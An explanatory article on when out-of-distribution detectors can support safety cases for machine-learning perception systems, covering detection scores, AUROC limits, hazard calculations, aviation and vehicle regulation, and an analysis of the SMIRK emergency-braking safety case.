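# When an out-of-distribution detector can support a safety argument

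## Models, unfamiliar inputs and safety cases

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector runs alongside a machine-learning model and flags inputs unlike those in the model's training data. A model that reads traffic signs returns an answer for every picture, even one that shows a sign from another continent or was taken through a cracked lens, and it may report as much confidence in that answer as in any other. If a detector flags the picture, the system can brake, refuse to answer or call a person instead. Developers who have to show that a model is safe often test it under stated conditions and rely on a detector to catch inputs outside those conditions.

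*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) dates the term "out-of-distribution detection" to 2017 and places the field beside anomaly detection, novelty detection and older work on classifiers that may abstain.

### Why test accuracy does not carry over

Developers usually build such a model by supervised learning. They collect examples, label each with the right answer, and adjust the model until its answers agree with the labels. Then they measure its accuracy on a test set, which is made up of examples kept out of training. Training and test examples normally come from the same pool, or probability distribution, so the test result is a good estimate of how the model will do on further examples from that pool. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is unlike the examples drawn from that distribution. The test set contains few or no such inputs, so a high score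 on it is little evidence of how the model will perform on them.

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, measured how much performance object detectors for driving cameras lose in conditions they weren't trained on. They trained five models to find and label cars, buses, trucks and people in about 12,000 clear daytime scenes, then ran them unchanged on scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness. They scored the models by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and rises as a model finds more of the objects, labels them correctly and draws fewer false boxes. Compared with clear daytime scenes, the models lost 50% to 63% of that score at night, 19% to 35% in rain, 16% to 24% in snow, and 3% at most in fog. The clear and bad-weather scenes come from separate collections, so other differences between the collections may have contributed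 to these losses. But the fog scenes come from the same collection as the night scenes, and the models lost almost nothing on them, which suggests that darkness caused most of the loss at night. At night the models kept most of their score for cars but lost more than 70% of it for buses and trucks, though the percentages for those two classes are rough because the night scenes contain only 57 buses and 22 trucks.

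Ordinary test accuracy can help a developer choose between models for unfamiliar conditions, but it does not show how far the chosen model's accuracy will fall, which must be known for a safety argument. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared many models on familiar and shifted data and found a strong correlation between the two accuracies, with exceptions such as some synthetic image corruptions and one set of tissue slides. The weather results fit that pattern. The five models rank in nearly the same order by clear-day score as by average score in bad weather, with one pair trading places. The size of the fall, however, varies a great deal with the kind of change. *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021), which built deliberately extreme shifts, reports average accuracy losses on one set of face photographs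 of about 10% under one shift and 71% under another.

### Changes in appearance and changes in content

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the distribution of labels given an input, p(y|x), does not. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The correct label for a bus is the same at night, and a better model could predict it.

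Semantic shift occurs when an input belongs to a class that the training labels do not include. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, give the example of a dog crossing the road when the model was trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes with no label for dogs. Any label the model chooses will be wrong, so the only correct response is to reject the input. Researchers also sort new classes by how much they differ from the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) uses the common terms near OOD for inputs that resemble the training data in some way and far OOD for more distinct ones.

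The terminology is not settled. Ferreira and colleagues themselves classify the dog as "novelty" and reserve "semantic shift" for known classes in unusual form, such as an overturned truck, or a pedestrian in winter clothes when the model was trained only on pedestrians in summer clothes. Most of the detection literature uses "semantic shift" in the wider sense given above.

Yang and colleagues explain that mainstream OOD detection concentrates on semantic shift, because researchers generally expect a good model to cope with changes in appearance. They make an exception for high-risk uses such as medical imaging, where a cautious designer may want to reject any input that departs from the training data. A detector's excellent published results may therefore come entirely from tests on new classes, so a car maker worried about darkness would have to test it again.

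### Score, threshold, rejection

Nearly all detectors follow the same rule, stated in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2025). The detector computes a score o(x) for the input x and rejects the input if o(x) ≥ τ, where τ is a threshold. Methods differ mainly in how they compute the score.

The simplest source is the classifier's own confidence. A classifier typically outputs a probability for each class, and a low top probability counts as a sign of unfamiliarity. The field began with this score, but neural networks often assign high probabilities to inputs from classes absent from their training data. In object detection, an object that the model misses altogether also has no confidence score, because the model scores only the boxes it draws. Mahin and colleagues found that for three of their five models, confidence stayed within about 0.02 of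 actual correctness, on average, in every kind of weather, but they computed that figure over the drawn boxes, so it leaves out missed objects.

Other detectors measure distance in feature space. A network turns each image into a list of numbers, called its features, and the detector records the average μ and the spread Σ (a covariance matrix) of these lists over the training data. A common score is the squared Mahalanobis distance, (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ), where x now stands for the features of the new input. This score measures distance relative to the spread of the training data. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) caution in *OOD-RL-Bench* that it works best when the training data form a roughly elliptical cloud.

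Reconstruction error is the difference between an input and the copy made by an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and then rebuilds it. An autoencoder trained only on familiar data should rebuild familiar inputs well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the error serves as a score of how unfamiliar an input is. Some autoencoders also rebuild unfamiliar inputs well, so a low error doesn't guarantee that an input is familiar.

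Density methods estimate an input's probability p(x) under the training distribution and use −log p(x) as the score, so improbable inputs score high. These estimates get worse as the number of dimensions grows, and Jaziri and colleagues note that they can also respond to low-level image statistics and so rank inputs wrongly.

In an invented example, ten daytime pictures held out from training get distances of 2, 4, 5, 7, 8, 10, 11, 13, 16 and 22. The developers will tolerate one needless rejection in ten, so they set the threshold at 20. Five night pictures get distances of 9, 15, 19, 25 and 30, so the detector rejects two and accepts three.

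The false alarm rate is the share of inputs the detector should accept but rejects, here 1 in 10, or 10%. The miss rate is the share it should reject but accepts, here 3 in 5, or 60%. If the developers lower the threshold to 14, both rates are 20%. At a threshold of 8.5, the detector rejects all the night pictures but also half of the daytime ones.

Before the night pictures arrived, the developers could control only the false alarm rate, which can be computed from daytime pictures alone. The miss rate depends on which unfamiliar inputs the detector receives, and five pictures of snow would have given a different rate. The example also assumes that the detector should reject every night picture. This is debatable, since the fog results suggest that a model can be correct on unfamiliar inputs, and its scope (the set of inputs on which it is correct) may differ from the set of inputs that look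 familiar.

### What AUROC leaves open

Research papers usually sum up a detector in one number that doesn't depend on a threshold, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of unfamiliar inputs rejected against the false alarm rate as the threshold moves through its whole range. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, so random guessing gives 50% and a perfect ordering gives 100%. In the example above, the night picture scores higher in 42 of the 50 possible pairings of a night picture with a daytime one, so the AUROC is 84%. It stays at 84% whether the threshold is 20, which lets three in five night pictures through, or 8.5, which lets none through.

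Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) show the same effect in real detectors in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*. They used two published methods, ODIN and SNGP, on models trained to sort small photographs into ten classes. They set each method's threshold to reject 5% of familiar images, then tested it on three collections of unfamiliar images.

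| Unfamiliar images | ODIN: AUROC | ODIN: miss rate | SNGP: AUROC | SNGP: miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet (assorted objects) | 99.1% | 4.3% | 97.4% | 14.1% |
| LSUN (rooms and outdoor scenes) | 97.9% | 11.4% | 99.1% | 5.0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 89.9% | 50.9% | 99.1% | 5.0% |

At this threshold, ODIN missed half of the house numbers despite an AUROC of almost 90%. SNGP performed worst on the collection where ODIN performed best, so a developer could not have predicted one detector's weak spot from the other's results. When the testers set ODIN's threshold using a separate collection of unfamiliar images, it missed only 17% of the house numbers but rejected nearly 20% of the familiar images.

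Many papers also report performance at a fixed threshold, but often in a form that is of little use to an engineer. A standard figure is the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate. If "positive" means unfamiliar, testers can find the threshold for this figure only by looking at the unfamiliar test images, and they commonly pick a new threshold for each collection. A deployed system runs at a single threshold, chosen before anyone knows what inputs will arrive. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend setting the threshold on familiar data, or on unfamiliar data not used in the final test. They also found that papers disagree about whether "positive" means familiar or unfamiliar, which changes the meaning of the figure. The terms "miss rate" and "false alarm rate" avoid this confusion. Hodge and colleagues want the safety requirement to state both rates instead of using a phrase like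 "a robust OOD detector".

### Operating conditions and the safety case

Engineers first need to decide where the system may operate. The envelope is the set of conditions in which developers have tested the model and make claims about its performance. Engineers write the envelope down as the operational design domain (ODD), using terms such as weather, place, speed or distance. For example, an ODD might set a maximum rainfall and list the permitted roads. The safety assurances no longer apply outside the ODD.

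An ODD is a description in words, while a training distribution belongs to a dataset, so the two do not necessarily match. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a sign reader for the European market. Its ODD excludes Chinese traffic signs but includes rare European ones, which the model may never have learned if they appear in only a handful of training images.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) lists its parts as a claim about safety, an argument for the claim, a body of evidence, and the operating context in which they hold. One hazard the paper discusses is a car that misses a stop sign and enters a junction at speed. A safety case for the sign reader might claim that it misses stop signs no more often than an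 agreed limit within the ODD. The argument would split this into smaller claims, for instance that the test pictures cover the whole ODD and that the model stays within the limit on them. The evidence would be the test results and the records of how the team gathered the pictures. Engineers often draw the structure in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of diagram symbols, with the top claim above its sub-claims and the evidence at the bottom. Each assumption has its own box, which matters because the argument holds only where its assumptions are true.

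Regulators have long asked for safety cases for nuclear plants, medical devices and air-traffic control, and now driverless cars need them too. On 24 June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes a safety case as the core of these rules. The draft also stressed the definition of an operational design domain (ODD), according to the law firm Sidley's summary, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must keep checking performance after the cars are on the road (UN News, 2026).

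### Where monitors come from

Safety engineers used monitors long before anyone applied them to neural networks. Monitors come from fault tolerance, the practice of building systems that stay safe when a part fails. A monitor is a simple component that checks whether a safety property still holds and triggers a corrective action if it does not. Older names include "safety kernel" and "safety bag". Ferreira and colleagues describe a factory robot that must not hit people. A laser measures the distance to the nearest obstacle, the monitor compares it with the robot's braking distance, and the robot stops if the margin is too small. In a related design, the simplex architecture, a decision block monitors a high-performance controller and switches to a simpler, more trustworthy one when it detects an error.

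The laser works because an engineer can state the safety property in terms of something the sensor measures directly. Nobody can do that for "this picture contains a pedestrian", which is why developers use machine learning for the task. An OOD detector used as a monitor checks a substitute property, whether the input resembles the training data, and its rule also comes from data. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from Airbus, Renault, Thales and other firms, includes such detectors among the options for protecting a learned component during operation. It adds that the methods were still a research topic and that their reliability "is not guaranteed".

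## The argument from a monitor to a trusted model

A developer who pairs a tested model with a monitor wants to conclude that users can trust the model as long as the monitor accepts its inputs. The conclusion needs five premises:

1. The model is safe enough inside the envelope.
2. The monitor catches departures from the envelope at a known rate.
3. The monitor's misses are not concentrated on the inputs where the model errs.
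4. Nobody is choosing inputs to evade the monitor.
5. The fallback, meaning whatever the system does after a rejection, is safe, and the system or its operator uses it.

Developers can support the claim about performance inside the envelope with ordinary testing, by collecting inputs there and counting the errors. The catch rate is harder to establish because it depends on which unfamiliar inputs arrive, as ODIN's results showed.

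Even a correct catch rate doesn't identify which inputs the monitor misses. A monitor that catches 95% of night scenes does little good if the other 5% are the scenes in which the model overlooks a pedestrian. The miss rate is also an average over collected inputs, but an attacker can cause a failure with just one input that the monitor accepts and the model gets wrong. Finally, rejecting an input prevents an accident only if the car then slows down or a person takes over in time.

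### Adding up the hazard

All five premises bear on one sum, the chance that a single input leads to harm:

hazard per input = P(inside) · P(error and accepted | inside) + P(outside) · P(error and accepted | outside) + P(rejected) · P(fallback fails | rejected)

The vertical bar means "given that". "Error" here means only an error that could cause harm, and an accepted input is one that the monitor lets through.

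Suppose 1% of a system's inputs come from outside the envelope. The monitor misses 5% of those and wrongly rejects 2% of the inputs from inside. Inside the envelope, the chance that the model errs and the monitor accepts the input is 0.0001. The model errs on 30% of inputs from outside the envelope. The fallback fails once in 1,000 rejections.

- Accepted errors inside the envelope contribute 0.99 × 0.0001 = 0.000099.
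- Accepted errors outside it contribute 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.00015.
- The monitor rejects 0.99 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0293 of all inputs, so failures of the fallback contribute 0.0293 × 0.001 = 0.000029.

The total is about 0.00028. Without the monitor, errors outside the envelope would contribute 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.003, and the total would be about 0.0031, eleven times as high.

Suppose the safety case has to show a hazard of at most 0.0005 per input. Evidence is load-bearing if the safety claim no longer follows without it. The monitor is load-bearing here because the system meets the target with it but has six times the allowed hazard without it. If only 0.1% of inputs were out of distribution, the hazard without the monitor would be about 0.0004, which already meets the target. The monitor would then add a margin but would not be load-bearing.

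The argument also depends on which inputs the detector misses. Multiplying 5% by 30% assumes that the model errs on the missed inputs no more often than on other out-of-distribution inputs. If the model errs on every missed input, the total rises to about 0.00063 and the system fails its target. The claim follows only if the model errs on no more than about 74% of the missed inputs.

The table changes one assumption at a time and gives the result per million inputs, for which the target is 500.

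| Change to the example | Errors inside | Errors outside | Fallback failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 150 | 29 | 278 |
| No monitor | 99 | 3,000 | 0 | 3,099 |
| Every missed input is also an error | 99 | 500 | 29 | 628 |
| Monitor misses 51% of outside inputs | 99 | 1,530 | 25 | 1,654 |
| Fallback fails once in 100 rejections | 99 | 150 | 293 | 542 |

With ODIN's miss rate on house numbers, the hazard is more than three times the target. That miss rate and the model's 30% error rate are both averages, so an attacker could raise the hazard further by choosing inputs that the monitor accepts and the model gets wrong. If every input from outside were of this kind, the hazard would be about 0.01, which is worse than having no monitor and no attacker.

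### Putting a detection rate into the sum

Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, built a similar sum for a component that recognises stop signs on public streets in Germany. A failure, in their example, is a missed stop sign with no warning that the output may be wrong. The chance of a failure has to stay below 0.002, with 99.99% statistical confidence. If the car never left the conditions the component was built for, testing alone could settle the matter. On 100,000 pictures of stop signs, the model would have to miss fewer than 149. (An average of 0.002 would allow 200, and the difference is a margin for luck in the test.)

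But the car may cross into France, or Germany may redesign its signs. Kläs and colleagues put the chance of such out-of-scope use at 0.0005, which would be estimated from fleet data and expert judgement. They then assume that the model fails on every out-of-scope input, because there are infinitely many and nobody can test a representative sample. Out-of-scope use therefore takes up a quarter of the permitted 0.002, leaving 0.0015 for failures in testing.

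Checks during operation can win some of that back. One kind of check flags outputs that are likely to be wrong even within scope. In the example it catches 85 of about 200 failures, and the sum credits it with 30%, the bottom of the confidence range, instead of the 42.5% observed. Another check reads the car's GPS position. Kläs and colleagues suppose that driving abroad makes up half of all out-of-scope use and that the location check catches 99% of it. The check therefore detects 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495 of all out-of-scope cases. The full bound is:

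p(unsafe) ≤ t · (1 − s − f) + s · (1 − d)

Here t is the upper limit on the failure rate found in testing, s is the chance of out-of-scope use (0.0005), f is the share of in-scope failures that the first check catches (0.30), and d is the share of out-of-scope cases detected (0.495). With both checks, the model can meet the target with a test failure rate of 0.0025 instead of 0.0015. But if one label in 1,000 in the test set is wrong, the permitted rate falls back to 0.0015.

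The value of d comes entirely from the location check. Kläs and colleagues also recommend running more advanced out-of-scope detectors as a last line of defence, but they consider it "questionable" to include those detectors' detection rates in the calculation. Developers have representative data only from inside the scope, so they cannot measure what share of real out-of-scope inputs a detector will catch. Theorists have since studied when such a rate can be guaranteed mathematically instead.

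*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) adopts the economist Sheila Dow's condition that a probability is measurable only if the range of possible outcomes and the structure that produces them are known with certainty. This condition explains why GPS is different. The car is either in Germany or not, and map data and receiver tests show how often the check gets this wrong. There is no complete list of the ways a street scene can be unfamiliar.

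In the worked example, 1 input in 100 comes from outside. Under these rules, if the model fails on every such input and the detector is given no credit, the system meets its target of 0.0005 only when fewer than about 1 input in 2,600 comes from outside. A location check that catches 49.5% of departures raises this limit to about 1 in 1,300. The developer would have to control where and when the system runs, and the safety argument could no longer rely mainly on the detector.

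The assumption of certain failure is harsh, given how well the object detectors for driving cameras coped with fog. A developer could also treat an out-of-distribution detector the way Kläs and colleagues treat GPS, by claiming a rate only for kinds of departure that testers can name and collect. Suppose that night, rain and foreign signs make up 80% of departures and the detector catches 95% of them. With no credit for the rest, it would count as catching 76% of all departures. If the error rate stays at 30%, the worked example would come to about 0.00085, still over the target. Most of that hazard comes from the 20% of departures that nobody had named, and measuring the detector more carefully on night scenes would not reduce that part.

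### What regulators and safety engineers ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects applicants to use monitors but does not specify a required detection rate. Under its *Concept Paper: guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024), which covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, applicants should detect inputs outside the learned component's operational design domain and provide functions that keep the component behaving as intended on those inputs. If the inputs lie outside the operational domain of the whole system, the system can no longer perform its intended function, and EASA expects alerts and procedures that keep the operation safe.

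EASA wants the monitor to check both the range of the input parameters and their distribution. Altitude and speed limits would check only the range, since each value could be within its limits while the combination was new to the model. Applicants should also monitor the model's outputs and confidence, and record the results. EASA calls monitoring relatively simple for tabular data and other low-dimensional inputs, and much more complicated for images or language. For images and language, it suggests that an out-of-distribution detector "could be envisaged".

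EASA sets no miss rate in these objectives and instead limits the consequences of a failure. At first, it will not accept learned components that contain items at the two highest assurance levels for airborne equipment, which cover functions whose failure could be catastrophic or nearly so. Approval of a monitored system under this guidance would therefore be weak evidence that a safety case can rest on a detector when lives directly depend on the function.

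American practice starts from individual projects. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer describe in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* how the Federal Aviation Administration and Collins Aerospace agreed on the evidence needed for a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes. The two parties chose this network as a low-risk trial because the pilot decides whether to follow its advice. The paper lists runtime monitors among the methods still being explored in Europe as an acceptable way to show compliance.

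The European rules are still changing. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act, and Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported that a second proposal was due in 2026. In June 2026 EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, with comments open until 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to advanced automation, in which the human user may be far away or absent, so a monitor in such a system cannot depend on a pilot to take over.

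Outside aviation, engineers often follow AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), the method Paterson and colleagues set out. In its last stage, deployment, the team logs its assumptions about the hardware, the sensors and the inputs the model is likely to receive, and builds monitors that match the written description of the operating environment. The team must then argue in the safety case that the system will handle any violation of these assumptions acceptably. SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system with a published safety case, follows this method and relies on an out-of-distribution detector.

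AMLAS also calls for people to monitor, on a slower timescale, whether the safety requirements are still appropriate. In a system that helps diagnose prostate cancer, deployment revealed a hazard that the designers had not listed. The model could correctly classify a sample as cancerous but mark too little of the tissue. An input detector cannot flag this error, because the input may be ordinary.

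ISO/PAS 8800 is an international specification on safety and AI for road vehicles. When it was still a proposal, Kläs and colleagues listed it among the standardisation efforts that were considering safety cases for learned components.

A requirement to have a monitor does little to establish how well the monitor works. Hodge and colleagues at the University of York, who reviewed detection methods for safety engineers, warn against inferring safety from a detector's scores. They found that some researchers treat "in distribution" as if it meant "safe" and "out of distribution" as if it meant "unsafe". A detector that is right 99% of the time may still leave a serious hazard in the remaining 1%. Most studies also examine only how unfamiliar data affects the model, not how the vehicle or robot behaves as a result.

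Hodge and colleagues raise two other caveats about the envelope. The first, which they call the semantic gap, is the difference between what the designers intended and what they wrote down. An input can meet the whole specification and still be a case that nobody meant the system to handle. The second, the feature gap, is the difference between what something is and how it looks. A new kind of object may share its texture or shape with a familiar one, so a detector that relies on such features may accept it. The model often relies on similar features, which gives a reason to doubt that the detector's misses and the model's errors are unrelated.

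Safety engineers can write such doubts into the safety case. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* describes a separate "confidence argument" about whether the stated context is valid, the evidence is sound and the reasoning connecting them holds. In the worked example, the 1% share of outside inputs belongs to the context and the 5% miss rate to the evidence. Multiplying the miss rate by the error rate is a step of reasoning, and it needs its own justification even if both numbers are correct.

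### After the monitor rejects an input

Kläs and colleagues derive a bound that counts a warning as a success. They leave the response to the rest of the system, which might switch to a less capable but proven algorithm, reduce speed, ask the driver to take over or perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as pulling over. Each of these responses can fail, so the hazard formula has a separate term for the fallback.

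Whether a response is safe depends on where the vehicle is. Paterson and colleagues give the example of a sign beside a motorway that applies only to vehicles taking the exit. A car that misjudges the sign's position and stops abruptly on the main carriageway may cause an accident. Braking hard there after the detector rejects an input is dangerous for the same reason, but it might be the right response as the car approaches a junction.

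The formula also requires the fallback's failure rate among rejected inputs, which may be much higher than its rate in ordinary conditions. In the worked example, the monitor rejects 293 of every 10,000 inputs, and 198 of these are false alarms from inside the envelope. A developer who tests emergency braking on dry roads learns mostly how the fallback performs in these false alarms. The other 95 are real departures, perhaps in heavy rain, where the car needs more distance to stop. If the fallback fails in 3% of the real departures and still only once in 1,000 false alarms, the total hazard is about 0.00055, which is over the target. A backup algorithm that uses the same camera as the model has a similar weakness, since the dirt on the lens that triggered the rejection also affects the backup.

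A detector must also work fast enough to leave time for a response. Hodge and colleagues found that very few papers on detectors report how long the computation takes, and even fewer consider the worst case. If a detector takes half a second, a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels almost 7 metres before the brakes engage. One design in their review looks ahead by calculating which states the system could reach over a short period, and it hands control to a safety controller if any of them is unsafe. Another, called FORTRESS, uses large pretrained models to plan a fallback on the spot. It treats a plan as safe if the plan stays away from known failure states, so this check too covers only the failures that somebody has foreseen.

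Calling a person is often the simplest fallback to specify. EASA (2026), in *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, tells regulators that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. They should ask whether the person's expected role is realistic in both normal and abnormal conditions, and how the applicant has dealt with alerts, override and training. One difficulty, according to the 2024 concept paper, is that as systems become more reliable, people depend on them without fully understanding how they fail, which makes human error more likely when they do fail. A person may also leave a task undone because they believe the machine is doing it. A driver who has not touched the wheel for an hour may be relying on the car in these ways when the monitor alerts them.

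The concept paper's guidance on voice interfaces describes a careful handover from speech to another means of interaction. A noisy cockpit or a stressed pilot can make speech recognition unreliable. When the system detects that recognition is no longer good enough, it should announce that it will suspend speech, make clear which other means of interaction will take over, confirm that the replacement is working, and offer a way back to speech when conditions allow. EASA considers simply muting the system unacceptable, because the pilot would lose the information along with the voice. A monitor that only switches off a model's output likewise deprives the user of the information that the output provided.

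Frequent false alarms undermine all of these arrangements. Hodge and colleagues warn that false alarms slow the system down and lead operators to distrust it, and EASA lists under-trust as a risk alongside over-trust. An alarm can also be needless when the input really is out of distribution. Hodge and colleagues describe a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. It should carry on under a black ceiling, which is unfamiliar but has no bearing on the task. In the worked example, the detector rejects 293 of 10,000 inputs. Two thirds of these rejections are false alarms, and many of the others are needless because the model would have been right on 70% of the out-of-distribution inputs. Only about 28 rejections prevent an error by the model. An operator who sees nine needless alarms for every useful one has some reason to start ignoring them. If operators ignore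 one alarm in ten and let the model's output stand, the hazard doubles to about 0.00056.

The burden also depends on what counts as one input. Kläs and colleagues note that the safety standard IEC 61508 sets a failure rate over time for functions that run continuously and a failure probability for functions that act on demand. The worked example involves a function that acts on demand, and each input is best read as one occasion, such as the approach to a junction. A camera that takes ten pictures a second takes 36,000 an hour, and a monitor that wrongly rejected 2% of them would raise 720 false alarms an hour. The developer could require several rejections in a row before the system reacts, but the system would then react later and might miss brief departures.

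Whether a lower threshold makes the system safer depends on the fallback. Suppose lowering the threshold cuts the miss rate from 5% to 1% and raises the false alarm rate from 2% to 10%. The hazard then falls from 0.00028 to 0.00024 if the fallback fails once in 1,000 rejections, but rises from 0.00054 to 0.0012 if it fails once in 100.

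## A published safety case that depends on a detector

SMIRK is a simulated emergency-braking system that stops a car when a pedestrian is in its path. The Swedish research institute RISE and several engineering companies built it because researchers had no open example of a complete safety case for a learned driving component. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents the safety case, with the 34 items of evidence that the AMLAS method calls for. The code and the 185 gigabytes of simulated data are public.

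The team kept the operational design domain very small. The car drives at up to 70 kilometres an hour on a single-lane country road, in clear daylight, with clean sensors and no other traffic. There is at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed.

### The hazard of braking for nothing

The team's hazard analysis found two ways the system could cause harm. It could miss a pedestrian, or it could brake when nobody is there, which the team calls ghost braking. Missing a pedestrian is the more severe failure, but the driver can still brake. Ghost braking can also kill, and the driver has almost no chance to counteract it. *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (Borg, Bronson and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper on the plans for SMIRK, ranked ghost braking as the main hazard because a vehicle behind might run into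 the braking car. The operational design domain does not include a vehicle behind the car, so the simulation can count cases of ghost braking but cannot reproduce the accidents they might cause.

The system decides whether to brake in five steps:

1. The radar finds an object, and the software calculates the time to collision. If this is under four seconds, the system takes the latest camera picture.
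2. YOLOv5, an open-source object-detection network that the team trained on simulated pedestrians, searches the picture for a person.
3. If YOLOv5 reports a person, an autoencoder checks whether that part of the picture resembles its training data.
4. A set of hand-written rules rejects physically impossible cases, such as a pedestrian in mid-air.
5. If every check passes, the car brakes at full power.

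The autoencoder is the out-of-distribution detector, and it can only cancel braking. It doesn't run when YOLOv5 overlooks a person, so it cannot reduce missed pedestrians. When the autoencoder rejects an input, the system leaves the driver in control. That is the right response to a traffic cone, but if the picture shows a person, the detector's false alarm causes the system to miss a pedestrian.

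### What the autoencoder checks

The autoencoder compresses its input by about 97%, to 1,024 numbers. The detector rejects any picture whose reconstruction error, the average squared difference between the picture and its reconstruction, is above 0.004. The team chose this threshold so that the number of pictures rejected from a validation set would roughly match the number of unfamiliar objects in it.

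The team first gave the autoencoder the whole camera picture. The results were promising for large changes such as nightfall or heavy fog, but a strange object on the road filled too little of the picture to raise the error much. The final version receives only the area that YOLOv5 marks, stretched to the typical proportions of a pedestrian.

The change narrowed what the detector can do. In the 2021 plans, its output was also supposed to show whether the car was still inside its operational design domain. The final detector is poorly suited to this because it runs only after YOLOv5 has reported a person. If darkness made YOLOv5 miss a pedestrian, the autoencoder would not run.

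### Results with and without the detector

Engineers who had not worked on the model tested it on 208,884 pictures kept out of development. The table gives the main results.

| Requirement | Limit | Model alone | Model with detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
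| Five-picture windows with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The safety case depends on the detector because the model alone makes twice as many false positives as the limit allows, but stays well within the limit with the detector.

A box counts as a false positive here if the area it shares with a pedestrian's true box is less than half of the total area the two boxes cover. A badly drawn box around a real person is therefore a false positive, even though braking would be correct. Within 80 metres, the model alone produced 330 false positives. The detector removed 307 of them, nearly all on geometric shapes that stood in for unfamiliar objects. The remaining 23 were badly drawn boxes around people.

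Whether the model fails without the detector depends on how many of the test pictures came from scenarios with shapes. The published totals imply that only 1,000 of the 208,884 did. With a third as many, the model alone would have produced about 125 false positives within 80 metres, under the 158 that the limit allows, and the safety case would not have needed the detector to meet that limit. The mix comes from the number of simulated scenarios, which was 616 for each human figure and 20 for each shape. It does not measure how often a driver meets an object that YOLOv5 would mistake for a person.

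The limits also come from outside the project. Borg and colleagues adapted most of the requirements from work by Gauerhof and others on a self-driving car approaching a pedestrian crossing, and took the 93% from an example in the AMLAS guidance. They checked that 93% was workable for SMIRK but did not derive the limits from an acceptable accident rate.

The other rows show that adding the detector increased misses. The number of pictures with a missed pedestrian within 50 metres rose from 165 to 2,927, which is still within the 7% limit. Repeated misses rose to 2.3% of five-picture sequences. The paper is inconsistent about the limit for repeated misses. Its written requirement is that 99% of sequences contain no more than one miss, which allows 1% to fail, but its results tables apply a limit of 3%. Under the written requirement, the model fails on false positives without the detector and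 on repeated misses with it, so neither version meets every requirement.

### The construction worker

The simulator offered eight human figures and five shapes, and the team divided them among three datasets so that no figure appeared in more than one.

| Data | People | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development | man in casual clothes, man in business clothes, woman in business-casual clothes | cylinder |
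| Internal test | woman in casual clothes, man in business-casual clothes | sphere, cone |
| Verification | woman in business clothes, child, male construction worker | cube, pyramid |

In the verification data, the detector caused 2,762 more pedestrians to be missed, all within 50 metres. Most of them were in the male slice (the pictures showing men), where misses rose from 54 to 2,600. Misses rose from 74 to 87 in the female slice and from 4,126 to 4,329 among children, most of whom were far away.

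The only figure in that male slice was the construction worker. The autoencoder was trained on people in casual and office clothes, so it probably reconstructed the worker's clothing badly and rejected him as unfamiliar. This is an inference from the data split, since Borg and colleagues do not discuss the increase. The internal test supports it, because the male figure there wore business-casual clothes and the detector raised misses only from 99 to 109, much the same as for the female figure.

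YOLOv5 recognised the worker almost every time, so the out-of-distribution detector was discarding correct answers. The operational design domain explicitly includes male road workers, but this worker was absent from the training data. The same is true of Hodge and colleagues' rare European traffic signs, which are within the domain but missing from the training data.

The overall miss rate was 3.2%, but the rate for the worker was much higher. All three verification figures moved through the same scenarios, so each appears in roughly 30,700 pictures within 50 metres. The detector added 2,546 misses for the worker, about 8.3% of his pictures, which is above the 7% limit. The system is also required to identify pedestrians whatever their appearance. Borg and colleagues checked one group separately against the limits. They chose children, whom they considered the most difficult, and found that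 the system missed 0.81% of them within 50 metres.

The false-alarm rate per picture also differs from the rate per encounter. Once the detector has rejected an object, SMIRK treats it as an anomaly in all later pictures, so one false alarm can cancel braking for the whole approach. The share of encounters affected could be above 8% if the rejections are scattered across many scenarios, or below 8% if they cluster in a few.

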